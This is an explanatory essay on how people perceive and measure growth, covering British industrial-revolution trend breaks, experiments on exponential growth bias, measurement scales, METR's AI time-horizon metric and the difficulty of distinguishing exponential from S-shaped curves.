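Suppose someone in 1830 had the output series that historians have since reconstructed. In *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, Crafts and Mills (2016) looked for trend breaks in these series. Industrial output grew by 0.67% a year until 1781 and by 2.66% afterwards. Growth in total output also rose in 1781, from 0.60% to 2.04% a year. Growth in output per person did not rise until 1822, when it went from 0.27% to 1.03% a year.

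These dates are less certain than they look. Crafts and Mills chose the ones for output per person by eye, guided by the history. Another team, using the same reconstruction extended to 2011, put the breaks in 1582 and 1853. The noise is also large compared with the change in trend. In the model Crafts and Mills fitted, the typical random disturbance in a single year was about 5% of output per person, so the economy had to grow at its faster trend for seven years before the extra growth equaled one typical disturbance.

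Earlier growth figures would also have misled our statistician. Output per person had grown by 0.76% a year in the half-century after the Black Death and by 0.82% in the second half of the seventeenth century, both slightly faster than in the first half of the nineteenth, and neither spurt had lasted. But the population was shrinking in those earlier periods, which left more land for each survivor, whereas in the early nineteenth century it was growing by more than 1.3% a year.

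Wrigley thinks that looking for an acceleration misses the point. By all earlier experience, the period's rapid population growth should have made people poorer, so it was already remarkable that average output held steady. To recognize this as evidence of change, people would have needed a good idea of what to expect.

The change appeared much earlier in industrial output than in output per person. According to the trend breaks that Crafts and Mills found, British industry had been growing at its new rate for 33 years when Colquhoun declared himself astonished in 1814. The trend in output per person did not change until eight years after that.

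## How well people judge growth by eye

Nobody had counted England's population, so Richard Price could argue that it was falling. People today usually have figures and charts, so their judgment of growth depends largely on how well they read them. Since the 1970s psychologists have tested this by showing people the start of an exponential series and asking how it will continue. The answers are usually much too low. Economists and psychologists call this exponential growth bias, which Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, define as the "tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively".

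### The pollution index

Wagenaar and Sagaria ran the best-known experiment in 1975, with psychology students at Penn State. They gave the students a pollution index for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked them to estimate, without calculating, its value five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is about 22,000.

According to *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977), most students answered as if the exponent were about a fifth of its true size when they saw a table, and a twenty-fifth when they saw a graph. The first error alone would take the index from 148 to about 400, and the second alone would take it to about 180. Someone who kept adding the last yearly increase, 93, would reach 613. The students also differed in how willing they were to name big numbers, which raised some of the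 answers.

Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls Wagenaar and Sagaria's study "seriously flawed", although researchers cite it more and more. One flaw is that Wagenaar and Sagaria published no details of the other series they tested. But people also underestimated growth in later experiments with different designs, so the finding no longer depends on this study.

Giving people more data points did not improve their estimates of growth. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, showed 128 students in Leiden the same rise from 3 to 148 as three, five or seven numbers. By their fitted equation, a typical student continued the series to about 780 after seeing three numbers, but only to about 320 after seeing seven. The right answer was about 8,100. People seem to judge growth by the gaps between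 neighboring values, which are smaller when the same rise is split into more values. The students who saw three numbers tended to give larger estimates, but they were no more sensitive to the growth rate.

Wagenaar and Timmers had seen the same effect in displays without numbers, including one of duckweed spreading over a pond. If it carries over to everyday life, someone who checks an index every month will expect less growth than someone who checks the same index once a year.

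### Why the guesses are too low

The simplest explanation is that people extend a straight line. Wagenaar and Sagaria thought instead that people multiply, as they should, but by too small a factor. The economists Levy and Tasoff proposed that a person's guess lies between the linear answer and the exponential one. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) gives formulas for both models. If the true value is x₀(1 + r)^t, people in Wagenaar and Sagaria's model believe it is a·x₀(1 + r)^(bt), where b is the share of the exponent they take into account and a is their willingness to name big numbers. In Levy and Tasoff's model, people believe it is p·x₀(1 + r)^t + (1 − p)·x₀(1 + rt), where p runs from 0 (linear) to 1 (correct).

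This table applies the three rules to a quantity that starts at 1 and keeps doubling, with a = 1 and b = p = 0.5.

| Doublings | True value | Straight line | Half the exponent | Half-and-half blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 2.8 | 6 |
| 5 | 32 | 6 | 5.7 | 19 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 | 32 | 518 |

After one doubling, none of the guesses is far off. After ten, the straight line gives about 1/93 of the true value and the half exponent gives 1/32, while the blend still gives about half.

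People's actual errors also grow with the number of doublings. In March 2020, Schonger and Sele asked 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them in science or engineering, about an imaginary epidemic that starts with 974 cases (*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, 2020). Some had to estimate the number of cases after 30 days. At 9% growth a day, which is not quite four doublings, the median answer was 5,000 and the correct answer was about 12,900. At 26% a day, or ten doublings, the median answer was 15,000 and the correct answer was about a million. The median answer was therefore too low by a factor of 2.6 at the slower rate and 67 at the faster one.

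A straight line would have given 3,600 and 8,600, a little below the students' answers. No single value of p fits both medians, and neither does any single value of b if a is 1. If a can vary too, Wagenaar and Sagaria's formula fits both when b is about a quarter, close to their estimate of a fifth. This is a weak test, because a formula with two adjustable numbers can fit almost any two medians.

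Falling series are a better test. Timmers and Wagenaar asked students in Utrecht to continue series like 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097, 403, which is the pollution index in reverse and reaches 3 five years later. The students did much better than with rising series, and the best quarter were about right. People can't simply be extending straight lines, because a straight line through these numbers would soon drop below zero. The result fits anchoring, the habit of starting from the numbers shown and not moving far enough from them. Anchoring causes a smaller error in the falling series because most of the fall has already happened by the last number shown, while nearly all of the rise in the original series is still to come.

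Jones (1984), in *Perception of inflation*, argued that people fit a polynomial, such as a quadratic, which bends upward less than an exponential does. That would explain why they notice that growth is speeding up in absolute terms but still guess too low. But the simplest polynomial through the Leiden numbers gives a higher forecast when there are more numbers, whereas the students' forecasts went down. None of these accounts fits all the evidence, and different people may well use different rules.

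### Counting cases in 2020

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online experiments with Americans, run in the second half of March 2020, when US coronavirus cases were doubling about every three days. In the first, participants guessed how many cases there had been on each of the past five days. Their average guesses lay almost on a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. They couldn't have been allowing for the epidemic to slow down, because the question was about the past. However, the question partly tested how closely they had followed the news.

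In the second experiment, some participants first read a three-sentence warning that cases were doubling every three days and that many people forget the spread gets faster. The warning made their guesses less linear but didn't remove the bias. In the third, everyone learned the doubling time and forecast the number of cases 15 days ahead. Those who first wrote down four intermediate guesses, three days apart, gave final estimates 173% higher than those who answered in one go. Both corrections also made people more supportive of social distancing.

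In *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti-Corona Measures*, Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021) repeated the third experiment that November with 128 German students, who had by then heard politicians talk about exponential growth for months. The students who went step by step gave estimates 142% higher than the other students'. They had also received a tip to double the number every three days, so the steps may not account for the whole difference. Jäckle and Ettensperger suspect that 10% to 15% of the American participants hadn't read the questions properly or had clicked at random, which would have raised the averages. The size of the American effect is therefore doubtful, but the German experiment found an effect in the same direction.

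Knowing about the bias doesn't seem to prevent it. Schonger and Sele asked students about cases growing at 26% a day, and most guessed too low. When asked afterwards about the other participants, more than 80% of the students thought that most had guessed too low. According to Lammers and colleagues, earlier work by Levy and Tasoff and others found that people who understand exponential growth least are especially sure of their forecasts. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) offered people help with the arithmetic for a price, and the amount people would pay had little to do with how much the help improved their answers.

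These mistakes can be expensive. Stango and Zinman used surveys that asked Americans what a $1,000 purchase would cost if they paid in 12 monthly installments, and then what interest rate that implied. Households that underestimated the rate more also borrowed more and saved less, even after the economists adjusted for many other differences. Some other trait could still explain both the underestimates and the borrowing and saving.

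### Asking for a date

Schonger and Sele found that how well people judge growth depends heavily on how the question is asked. They described the same growth either as a percentage or as a doubling time, and asked either how many cases there would be in 30 days or how long it would take to reach a million.

| Description of growth | Question | Share who underestimated growth | Median answer | Correct answer |
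|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | Cases in 30 days | 90% | 15,000 | about 1 million |
| Doubles every 3 days | Cases in 30 days | 67% | 256,000 | about 1 million |
| 26% a day | Days until 1 million | 42% | 30 | 30 |
| Doubles every 3 days | Days until 1 million | 21% | 30 | 30 |

The last version is easy partly because 974 reaches about a million after ten doublings, which at three days each take thirty days. Mistakes also matter less there, since someone who counts one doubling too few gets half the cases but a date only three days out. The shares also leave out people who erred in the other direction. Still, Timmers and Wagenaar found something similar in 1977. When they asked students for the year in which a falling series would reach a given level, even the weaker students were at most about two years out.

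Schonger and Sele also asked what would happen if growth slowed from 26% a day to 9%. This would prevent about 986,000 cases in 30 days, but the median answer was 8,600. Students who were told about doubling times and asked how much time the country would gain gave a median answer of 50 days, which was correct. People who underestimate how much slower growth reduces a total would probably also underestimate how much faster growth increases it.

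### What a log scale gains and loses

People sometimes judge growth better from numbers than from graphs. *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures* (Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar, 2020) describes a worldwide online experiment in which people underestimated future coronavirus cases less when they saw past cases as raw numbers instead of a graph. The type of graph also matters. ScienceAlert reports that when British researchers asked more than 4,000 people to forecast a fictitious company's sales, people forecast lower sales from bar charts than from the same data in another format.

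People forecast exponential growth more accurately when it is plotted on a log scale. Hutzler and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, showed 122 people 20 epidemic charts each. On ordinary scales, participants badly underestimated growth, especially when the epidemic was far advanced, but on log scales their predictions were close to correct. Findings by Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) suggest this is because a log scale turns exponential curves into straight lines, which people extend more accurately. Their 521 participants extended linear trends accurately but underestimated noisy exponential ones, whether they pointed to a spot on the chart or named a number.

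Melnik-Leroy and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, found that a log scale helped people predict, but that they read off values better on an ordinary scale. Small misreadings on a log scale cause large errors. Between 1,000 and 10,000 on the axis, pointing too high by less than a third of the distance doubles the answer. Readers can also easily forget that a step from one million to two million adds ten thousand times as much as an equally long step from 100 to 200.

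### Seeing growth that isn't there

In most of these experiments, the correct answer assumes that growth continues as before. Wagenaar and Timmers told their students that it would, but real growth may not. Jäckle and Ettensperger's participants learned that American cases had doubled from 25,000 to 50,000 in the three days to March 25, 2020. Five more doublings would have brought the total to 1.6 million by April 9. Because growth had slowed, the United States had recorded fewer than half a million by then. A perfect calculation from those three days would have been too high by a factor of more than three, and a guess that counted as biased in the experiment could have been a better forecast.

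Noise can also look like acceleration. Suppose a quantity has the same underlying growth rate every year, and chance pushes each year's rate up or down independently. Any order of three yearly rates is then equally likely, so there is a one in six chance that each will be higher than the last. Someone who follows a dozen unrelated series like this has an 89% chance of finding at least one that seems to be speeding up. Five rising rates in a row are much stronger evidence, because chance would produce them only once in 120 tries. But they take five years to collect, and someone following a dozen series would still have about a 10% chance of seeing such a run in at least one.

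### Reading a chart in practice

The experiments suggest that people judge growth better when they first convert percentages into doubling times. Schonger and Sele recommend dividing 72 by the percentage, a variant of the rule that uses 70. It is then better to ask when the quantity would reach a level that matters than how large it will be in ten years, and to write down each doubling along the way. However the question is asked, the answer still depends on growth continuing.

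Drawing the same data on both scales also helps, because readers can judge the trend on the log chart and see how much has been added on the ordinary one. These experiments used only straight lines and plain exponentials, so they don't show how well people recognize growth that is faster than exponential. People would probably recognize it most easily on a log chart, since they judge straight lines well and would only have to notice an upward bend. They can also check without a chart by listing how long each doubling took and seeing whether the times get shorter.

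## Choosing what to measure and on what scale

We can't check whether doubling times are getting shorter without knowing what counts as a doubling. This is easy for coronavirus cases, since 2,000 cases are twice as many as 1,000, but intelligence has no such unit. The claim that machine intelligence is growing exponentially means nothing until someone specifies what is doubling. Progress across the same AI systems can look linear, exponential, or as if it will reach infinity in a finite time, depending on the measure chosen.

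Scales differ in the comparisons they allow. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like a league table that ranks teams without showing how far apart they are. On an interval scale, equal differences mean equal amounts, but the zero is arbitrary. On a ratio scale, zero means none of the quantity, so one value can be twice another. Length, money and time have ratio scales.

Only a ratio scale, which has a true zero, can show that growth is exponential. Suppose a pan of water warms from 10 to 20 to 40 degrees Celsius. The number doubles each time, which fits exponential growth. In Fahrenheit the same readings are 50, 68 and 104, rises of 36% and 53%, which fit faster than exponential growth. The percentages differ because both scales have an arbitrary zero. The second rise is twice as large as the first on either scale, so an interval scale is enough to show that something is speeding up in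 absolute terms. An ordinal scale can show only that one system is better than another.

### Hutter's chess programs

In the earlier chess example, Hutter gives perfect play a skill of 1 and supposes that the best program's skill, I, rises steadily, equalling t at time t. The programs reach perfection at time 1 without any explosive growth. He then measures the same programs by 1/(1 − I), and their skill becomes infinite at time 1. This table adds a third scale, 1,000 to the power I, on which the same progress is exponential.

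| Time | Skill I | 1,000 to the power I | 1/(1 − I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 32 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 178 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 501 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 933 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | infinite |

All three scales rank the programs in the same order, so the order alone is no reason to prefer one scale over another. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because a program with 0.001 more skill seems only a tiny bit more intelligent.

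The other scale can also make sense, though. Suppose I is the share of moves a program plays without a mistake. Then 1/(1 − I) is the average number of moves per mistake. Going from one mistake in 10 moves to one in 100 is a big improvement for a chess player, and a bigger one for a pilot. Hutter also allows that among nearly perfect minds a tiny advantage could decide who survives or holds power, much as split seconds decide races.

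Some facts, such as the date a program first beat the world chess champion, stay the same however the scale is stretched. Forecasters can collect such dates without agreeing on a unit, but the gaps between the dates depend on which events they choose, as with Modis's milestones.

### Scores, ratings and indices

Most AI tests report the percentage of questions a system gets right. A system that scores 60% on a mathematics test has correctly answered one and a half times as many questions as one that scores 40%, but it isn't necessarily one and a half times as good at mathematics. Scores also have to flatten as they approach 100%, so a plot of scores over time will look something like an S-curve even if the systems' improvement never slows. Small gains near the top can matter a lot. Going from 90% to 98% cuts errors by a factor of five, and so does going from 50% to 90%. Once the best systems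 all score close to the maximum, the test is saturated and can no longer be used to distinguish them.

Hutter's own measure of general intelligence, which averages performance over all possible environments, has a similar limit. It runs from 0 to 1, so no curve drawn on it could go to infinity, however capable machines became.

Ratings avoid the ceiling by comparing players with each other. In the Elo system used in chess, the expected result for player A against player B is 1/(1 + 10^((B − A)/400)), where A and B are their ratings. Leaving draws aside, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one and a 120-point lead about two to one, whether the players are beginners or masters. Each equal increase in the lead therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor. The zero is arbitrary, so a player rated 2,000 is not twice as good as one rated 1,000.

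The odds of winning form a ratio scale. If a program gains 120 rating points every year, its rating rises in a straight line, while its odds against any fixed opponent double each year. Both descriptions are correct. In chess, the odds are also close to what people mean by skill, since the point of the game is to win. But most work has no opponent, and a system that outscores its rival on a programming test 1,000 times out of 1,001 may write only slightly better programs.

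A capability index combines many tests into one number. The method, item-response theory, comes from school and psychological testing and estimates the test takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together. The index from the research group Epoch AI treats each whole test as one question. It models a system's score as 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))), where C is the system's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply the test separates weaker systems from stronger ones.

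Suppose a is 1. A system whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%, and one that is two units more capable scores 88%. If system X gets 50% on an easy test and system Y gets 88%, Y is two units ahead of X. If Y gets 12% on a hard test and system Z gets 50%, Z is two units ahead of Y. Z is therefore four units ahead of X, even though the two never took the same test. Chains like this let an index cover many generations of AI systems, which few single tests can do. Epoch AI's main limitation when it looked for an acceleration was the shortage of tests with a wide enough range.

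The index has no natural zero, so a doubled score has no meaning. The distances between scores are also less reliable than they look, because they depend on the assumption that every test follows a curve of the same shape. A different curve would change those distances but keep the systems in nearly the same order. The index can also climb faster than broader ability does if researchers add many hard programming and mathematics tests just as companies are training their systems for those subjects.

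### How METR computes a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their ability in a familiar unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure.

METR first hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid timings and uses an expert's estimate instead.

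Each AI system then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results, in effect assuming that the odds of success on a task of length t are (h/t)^β. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are even, so h is the system's 50% time horizon.

For a system with a horizon of one hour and a β of 0.6, roughly the value that METR's figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 imply, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. Such a system succeeds on about 60% of half-hour tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks, 40% of two-hour tasks and 30% of four-hour tasks. Its success rate reaches 80% only on tasks of about six minutes or less.

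The horizon therefore measures task difficulty, not how long a system can work alone. AI systems usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do. A system also doesn't have an even chance of solving every task near its horizon. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

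### How a straight line becomes an exponential

METR's tasks take people anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours, and their lengths are spread roughly evenly on a log scale. Imagine a simpler set with ten tasks at each of ten lengths: 1 minute, 2 minutes, 4 minutes and so on up to 512. Suppose each system solves every task up to some length and none that are longer. A system that scores 50% can do tasks of up to 16 minutes, one that scores 60% up to 32 minutes, and one that scores 70% up to 64 minutes. If scores rise by ten percentage points a year, the horizon doubles every year.

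Something similar happens with the real tasks. A commenter on shash42's 2025 blog post *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the raw score rose from about 66% to 75% between OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, while the time horizon roughly tripled.

The post suggests that METR's choice of success curve practically guarantees an exponential trend. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that very different curves produce the same trend, and that it comes from using tasks spread on a log scale and from raw scores rising at a roughly steady rate. The employee seems to be right, because the arithmetic doesn't force scores to keep rising. They could have stalled for two years, and the horizon would have stalled too.

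The straight line in the raw scores depends on the set of tasks at least as much as the exponential trend in time horizons does. If METR had written the same number of tasks for each additional hour of length, the same systems' scores would have curved upward too. Their time horizons would in principle have stayed the same, which is an advantage of the time horizon over a percentage score.

It is harder to say whether human time is a good scale for ability. The time people need may grow exponentially with difficulty, because a big job breaks down into several medium ones, and each of those into several small ones. A system that climbs one level of difficulty a year would then show exponential growth in hours. Taking hours literally also leads to odd conclusions. The horizon rose from just under five hours with Claude Opus 4.5 to about twelve with Claude Opus 4.6, so that single upgrade added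 more hours than all earlier AI research combined, although it was only about 1.3 doublings.

### Equal multiples that are not equal gains

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. In October 2026, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated how hard each task was for AI from which systems had solved it, and let difficulty follow any smooth curve that never falls as tasks get longer.

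The result is close to METR's straight line over most of the range, but the curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person half an hour is barely harder for an AI than one that takes two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If horizons were read off this curve, systems that improved at a steady rate would seem to improve faster across the flat stretch and then slow down again.

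To check that their curve was better and not just more flexible, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly hid about a fifth of the task families and predicted the results on them. Both versions of their curve beat the straight-line method on all twelve accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The methods give nearly the same results for the strongest systems, so the finding matters more for reading the older part of METR's chart than the newest points. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

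They also plotted each system's ability as a number without units of time. After they adjusted the scale's zero point and unit size, these numbers matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly. The same chart can therefore show ability rising linearly or horizons rising exponentially, and we can't tell from the test results which describes intelligence better.

The curve may not stay straight for tasks longer than those METR has. If it flattens again, horizons could jump from days to weeks with little gain in ability, and if it steepens, horizons could grow only slightly despite a large gain.

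### Which errors matter

METR's staff openly acknowledge that their time-horizon estimates are rough. Thomas Kwa of METR, who helped lead the development of the method, gave a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026). For Claude Opus 4.6, the interval was 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). One main reason for the uncertainty is that METR has few long tasks. In 2025, when the best models had horizons between one and four hours, METR's set had only 14 tasks of that length, by shash42's count. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks but got a horizon of 59 minutes because it solved none of the few two-to-four-hour tasks.

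The fitted curve can also produce odd estimates near the edge of the data. In a note for METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alexander Barry changed the records so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better. Occasional failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve, so it crossed the 50% line at a longer task length. Barry also found that a single person's time on a task can easily be off by a factor of two or three, and that the longest tasks are probably shorter than METR's figures suggest.

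Many of these errors affect the horizons more than the growth rate. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, the line on a log chart moves up but its slope stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the human timings in several ways. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

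Errors that grow with task length are more dangerous because they change the slope of the trend line. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. Kwa passes on a colleague's related worry that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so a consistent mistake in estimating their length could create or hide an acceleration.

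Other objections concern what the horizon represents. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are too artificial, and METR's human testers too few and unrepresentative, for the chart to be evidence about AI replacing workers. The chart can still show whether systems are improving at these tasks, but the objection is a good reason not to read an eight-hour horizon as the ability to do a day's work. Kwa notes that horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. He also expects that a system with twice the horizon will need help perhaps half as often, but that helping it will take longer each time.

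Companies can apply the same scale to their own work. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied with the kind of work as well as its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code for serving models.

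### Rules for choosing a measure

A good measure has a unit that means something outside the test, such as hours, dollars or mistakes per thousand decisions. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes one in dollars, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and the six systems it tested had horizons between $0 and $3,300.

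The unit also has to track how hard the tasks are for machines. Kwa reports that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and an AI's chance of completing it on one set of freelance programming jobs. A horizon measured in dollars would therefore have been almost useless for those jobs, even though it would have been easy to understand.

The measure needs to include tasks that the best systems still fail. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were using new, harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and public systems reached horizons of up to 27 hours on them. High reliability is even harder to measure. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If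 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect system would never reach 99%.

When the tasks in a test change, the result can look like a change in the systems. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error, but the trend looked slightly different. Testers should therefore keep the tasks fixed for as long as possible. When the tasks have to change, testers should also run the older systems on the new tasks and re-estimate the whole trend.

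People should also choose the measure and the scale before they see the curve. In the training contest, volunteers cut the time needed from about 45 minutes to under two. A chart of minutes has to flatten because no run can take less than zero time, but a chart of speed has no ceiling. Both are valid ratio scales. Anyone using the contest as evidence of acceleration should write down which measure they will use, and how fast it would have to improve, before the next record comes in.

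## Telling exponential growth from a straight line or an S-curve

Even with a good measure chosen in advance, early readings usually fit several curves. A straight line is the easiest to rule out, because an exponential bends visibly away from it within a doubling or two. An S-curve is much harder to rule out, because it can match an exponential until it is halfway to its ceiling.

### How far an exponential bends

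An exponential curve lies below the straight line joining its first and last points, and the gap is largest near the middle. If the quantity grows at rate g over a window of length w, the gap is at most about (gw)²/8 of the curve's middle value when gw is small. The line's height at the midpoint is the average of the two end values. Relative to the curve's middle value, those ends are e^(gw/2) and e^(−gw/2), and their average is 1 + (gw)²/8, plus terms that are tiny when gw is small.

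An economy that grows at 2% a year for ten years has a gw of 0.2, so the sag is 0.04/8, or 0.5%. For a series that doubles every year, g is about 0.69, and the sag is 6% after one year and about 25% after two. The sag depends only on the number of doublings in the window.

| Doublings in the window | Time needed at 2% a year | Time needed if doubling every year | Sag below the straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
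| 0.3 | 10 years | 3.5 months | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 17 years | 6 months | 1.5% |
| 1 | 35 years | 1 year | 6% |
| 2 | 69 years | 2 years | 25% |
| 3 | 104 years | 3 years | 59% |

Whether anyone can detect an exponential curve's sag below the straight line joining its endpoints depends on the noise. With ten evenly spaced readings whose errors are independent, the sag must be about twice the typical error before a statistician can be 95% confident that the curve bends. At 2% growth a year for ten years, the sag is about half a percent, so each reading must be accurate to about a quarter of a percent. British output per person grew at 1.03% a year after 1822, and at that rate the sag would take about 60 years to reach 5%, the size of one typical yearly disturbance.

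Sharp, Browning and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry*, had the same problem with a simulated coral reef growing back after damage. They took 30 readings in the first half-year, with a typical error of about a quarter of the coral's level, but the growth curve dips less than 3% below a straight line over that time. Their results were nearly the same for linear growth as for exponential growth.

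METR's time horizons are well past the stage where exponential growth is hard to tell from a straight line. They doubled about every seven months from 2019 to March 2025, which is roughly ten doublings, and METR found that an exponential fitted them much better than a straight line.

### Why early data say so little about the ceiling

The logistic curve follows the equation y′ = k(1 − y/L)y, where y is the level, y′ is its growth per unit of time, L is the ceiling, and k is the percentage growth rate at the very start. Dividing both sides by y gives the percentage growth rate at any level, k(1 − y/L). This rate is 99% of k when y is at 1% of the ceiling, and half of k when y is at half the ceiling.

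Early data are therefore good for estimating k, because almost nothing is holding growth back yet. To find L, you have to measure how far the growth rate has fallen below k, and at first it has hardly fallen. This table shows the growth rate of a quantity that has reached 10, if k is 40% a year.

| Ceiling | Growth rate when the quantity is at 10 |
|---|---|
| 20 | 20% |
| 100 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 39.6% |
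| 10,000 | 39.96% |
| none | 40% |

To tell a ceiling of 1,000 from one of 10,000, you would have to measure growth to within a fraction of a percentage point. Solving the equation for the ceiling gives L = y/(1 − g/k), where g is the current growth rate. If g is 99% of k, the ceiling is 100 times the present level. Misjudging the ratio as 98% halves that estimate, and misjudging it as 100% implies no ceiling at all.

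Even data that run to the middle of the growth period can be inadequate for estimating an S-curve's ceiling. Sharp and colleagues found that 30 readings of their simulated coral at an early and a middle date left a far wider range of possible ceilings than 30 readings spread over early, middle and late dates, even though the coral had already reached about four fifths of its ceiling by the middle date.

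Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, describe an S-curve, or sigmoid, that is exactly exponential until it reaches half its ceiling. They replace the term (1 − y/L), which slows growth gradually, with one that has no effect before that point. A curve with a ceiling of 1,000 and one with a ceiling of a million are then identical until they reach 500, so even perfect measurements couldn't distinguish them before then.

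Three perfect readings are enough to determine a true logistic curve. But a forecaster rarely knows that a process is logistic, and Sandberg and colleagues warn that assuming so creates "spurious certainty". When a new technology spreads, for example, all the early data come from enthusiasts. If everyone else behaves differently, those data can't be used to predict when growth will slow. In one of the team's simulations, two epidemics in populations with different immunity and incubation periods followed the same curve for 18 days and then diverged sharply.

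### The inflection point that keeps moving

Forecasters who fit an S-curve anyway tend to place its inflection point near the present. Sandberg and colleagues simulated a contagion and fitted a new logistic curve each time more cases came in. Until the real inflection point, the estimated one stayed close to the date of each forecast. The estimated ceiling tended toward twice the current number of cases, because a logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point. They see a similar pattern in decades of predictions that world oil production was about to peak.

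The error is probably biased toward an early ceiling, because a logistic curve can grow more slowly than an exponential but never faster. If the last few readings happen to be low, the fitted curve can follow them by starting to level off. If they happen to be high, it can't bend upward to follow them, so they don't produce an equal error in the other direction.

Sandberg and colleagues recommend treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound. This assumes that whatever slows growth strengthens at least in proportion to the quantity that is growing. If it is already strong at the start and then hardly increases, the estimate could be too high.

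Better data don't necessarily solve the problem. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, modeled Spain's first coronavirus wave, with people moving into and out of lockdown. In their model, the curve of active cases bends downward after a lockdown begins, whether the lockdown ends the epidemic or only slows its exponential growth. They fitted the model to cases up to March 29, 2020. It matched those cases well, but gave only a 26% chance that cases would peak under the existing measures.

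Cases did peak around April 18, but Spain had tightened its lockdown on March 30, so the peak doesn't make the forecast wrong. To test whether poor data caused the uncertainty, Castro and colleagues generated complete, error-free case data from their own equations and fitted the model to the growth phase. The range of possible futures still widened very fast. The simulated lockdown was too weak to stop the epidemic, and the fit gave a 3% chance that it would succeed. Error-free data therefore helped to show whether the epidemic would turn, but were much less helpful for predicting how large it would become. Adding more data didn't always reduce the uncertainty.

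### An S-curve for AI

METR doesn't fit a logistic curve to its time horizons because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. It adds that small differences in early data can lead to "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading systems, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and puts the inflection point at June 6, 2025. METR had earlier tried the same kind of curve on data up to March 2025 and found an inflection point far in the future.

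Part of the difference arises because the two fits measure error on different scales. METR fits its trend to the logarithms of the horizons, so an error of 10% counts the same for every system. Ge and colleagues minimized the squared error in minutes, so missing a one-minute horizon by 100% adds 1 to the total error, while missing a 160-minute horizon by 10% adds 256. Their fit therefore depends almost entirely on the systems released from September 2024 onward, which Ge and colleagues describe as lying on the nearly straight part of the S-curve.

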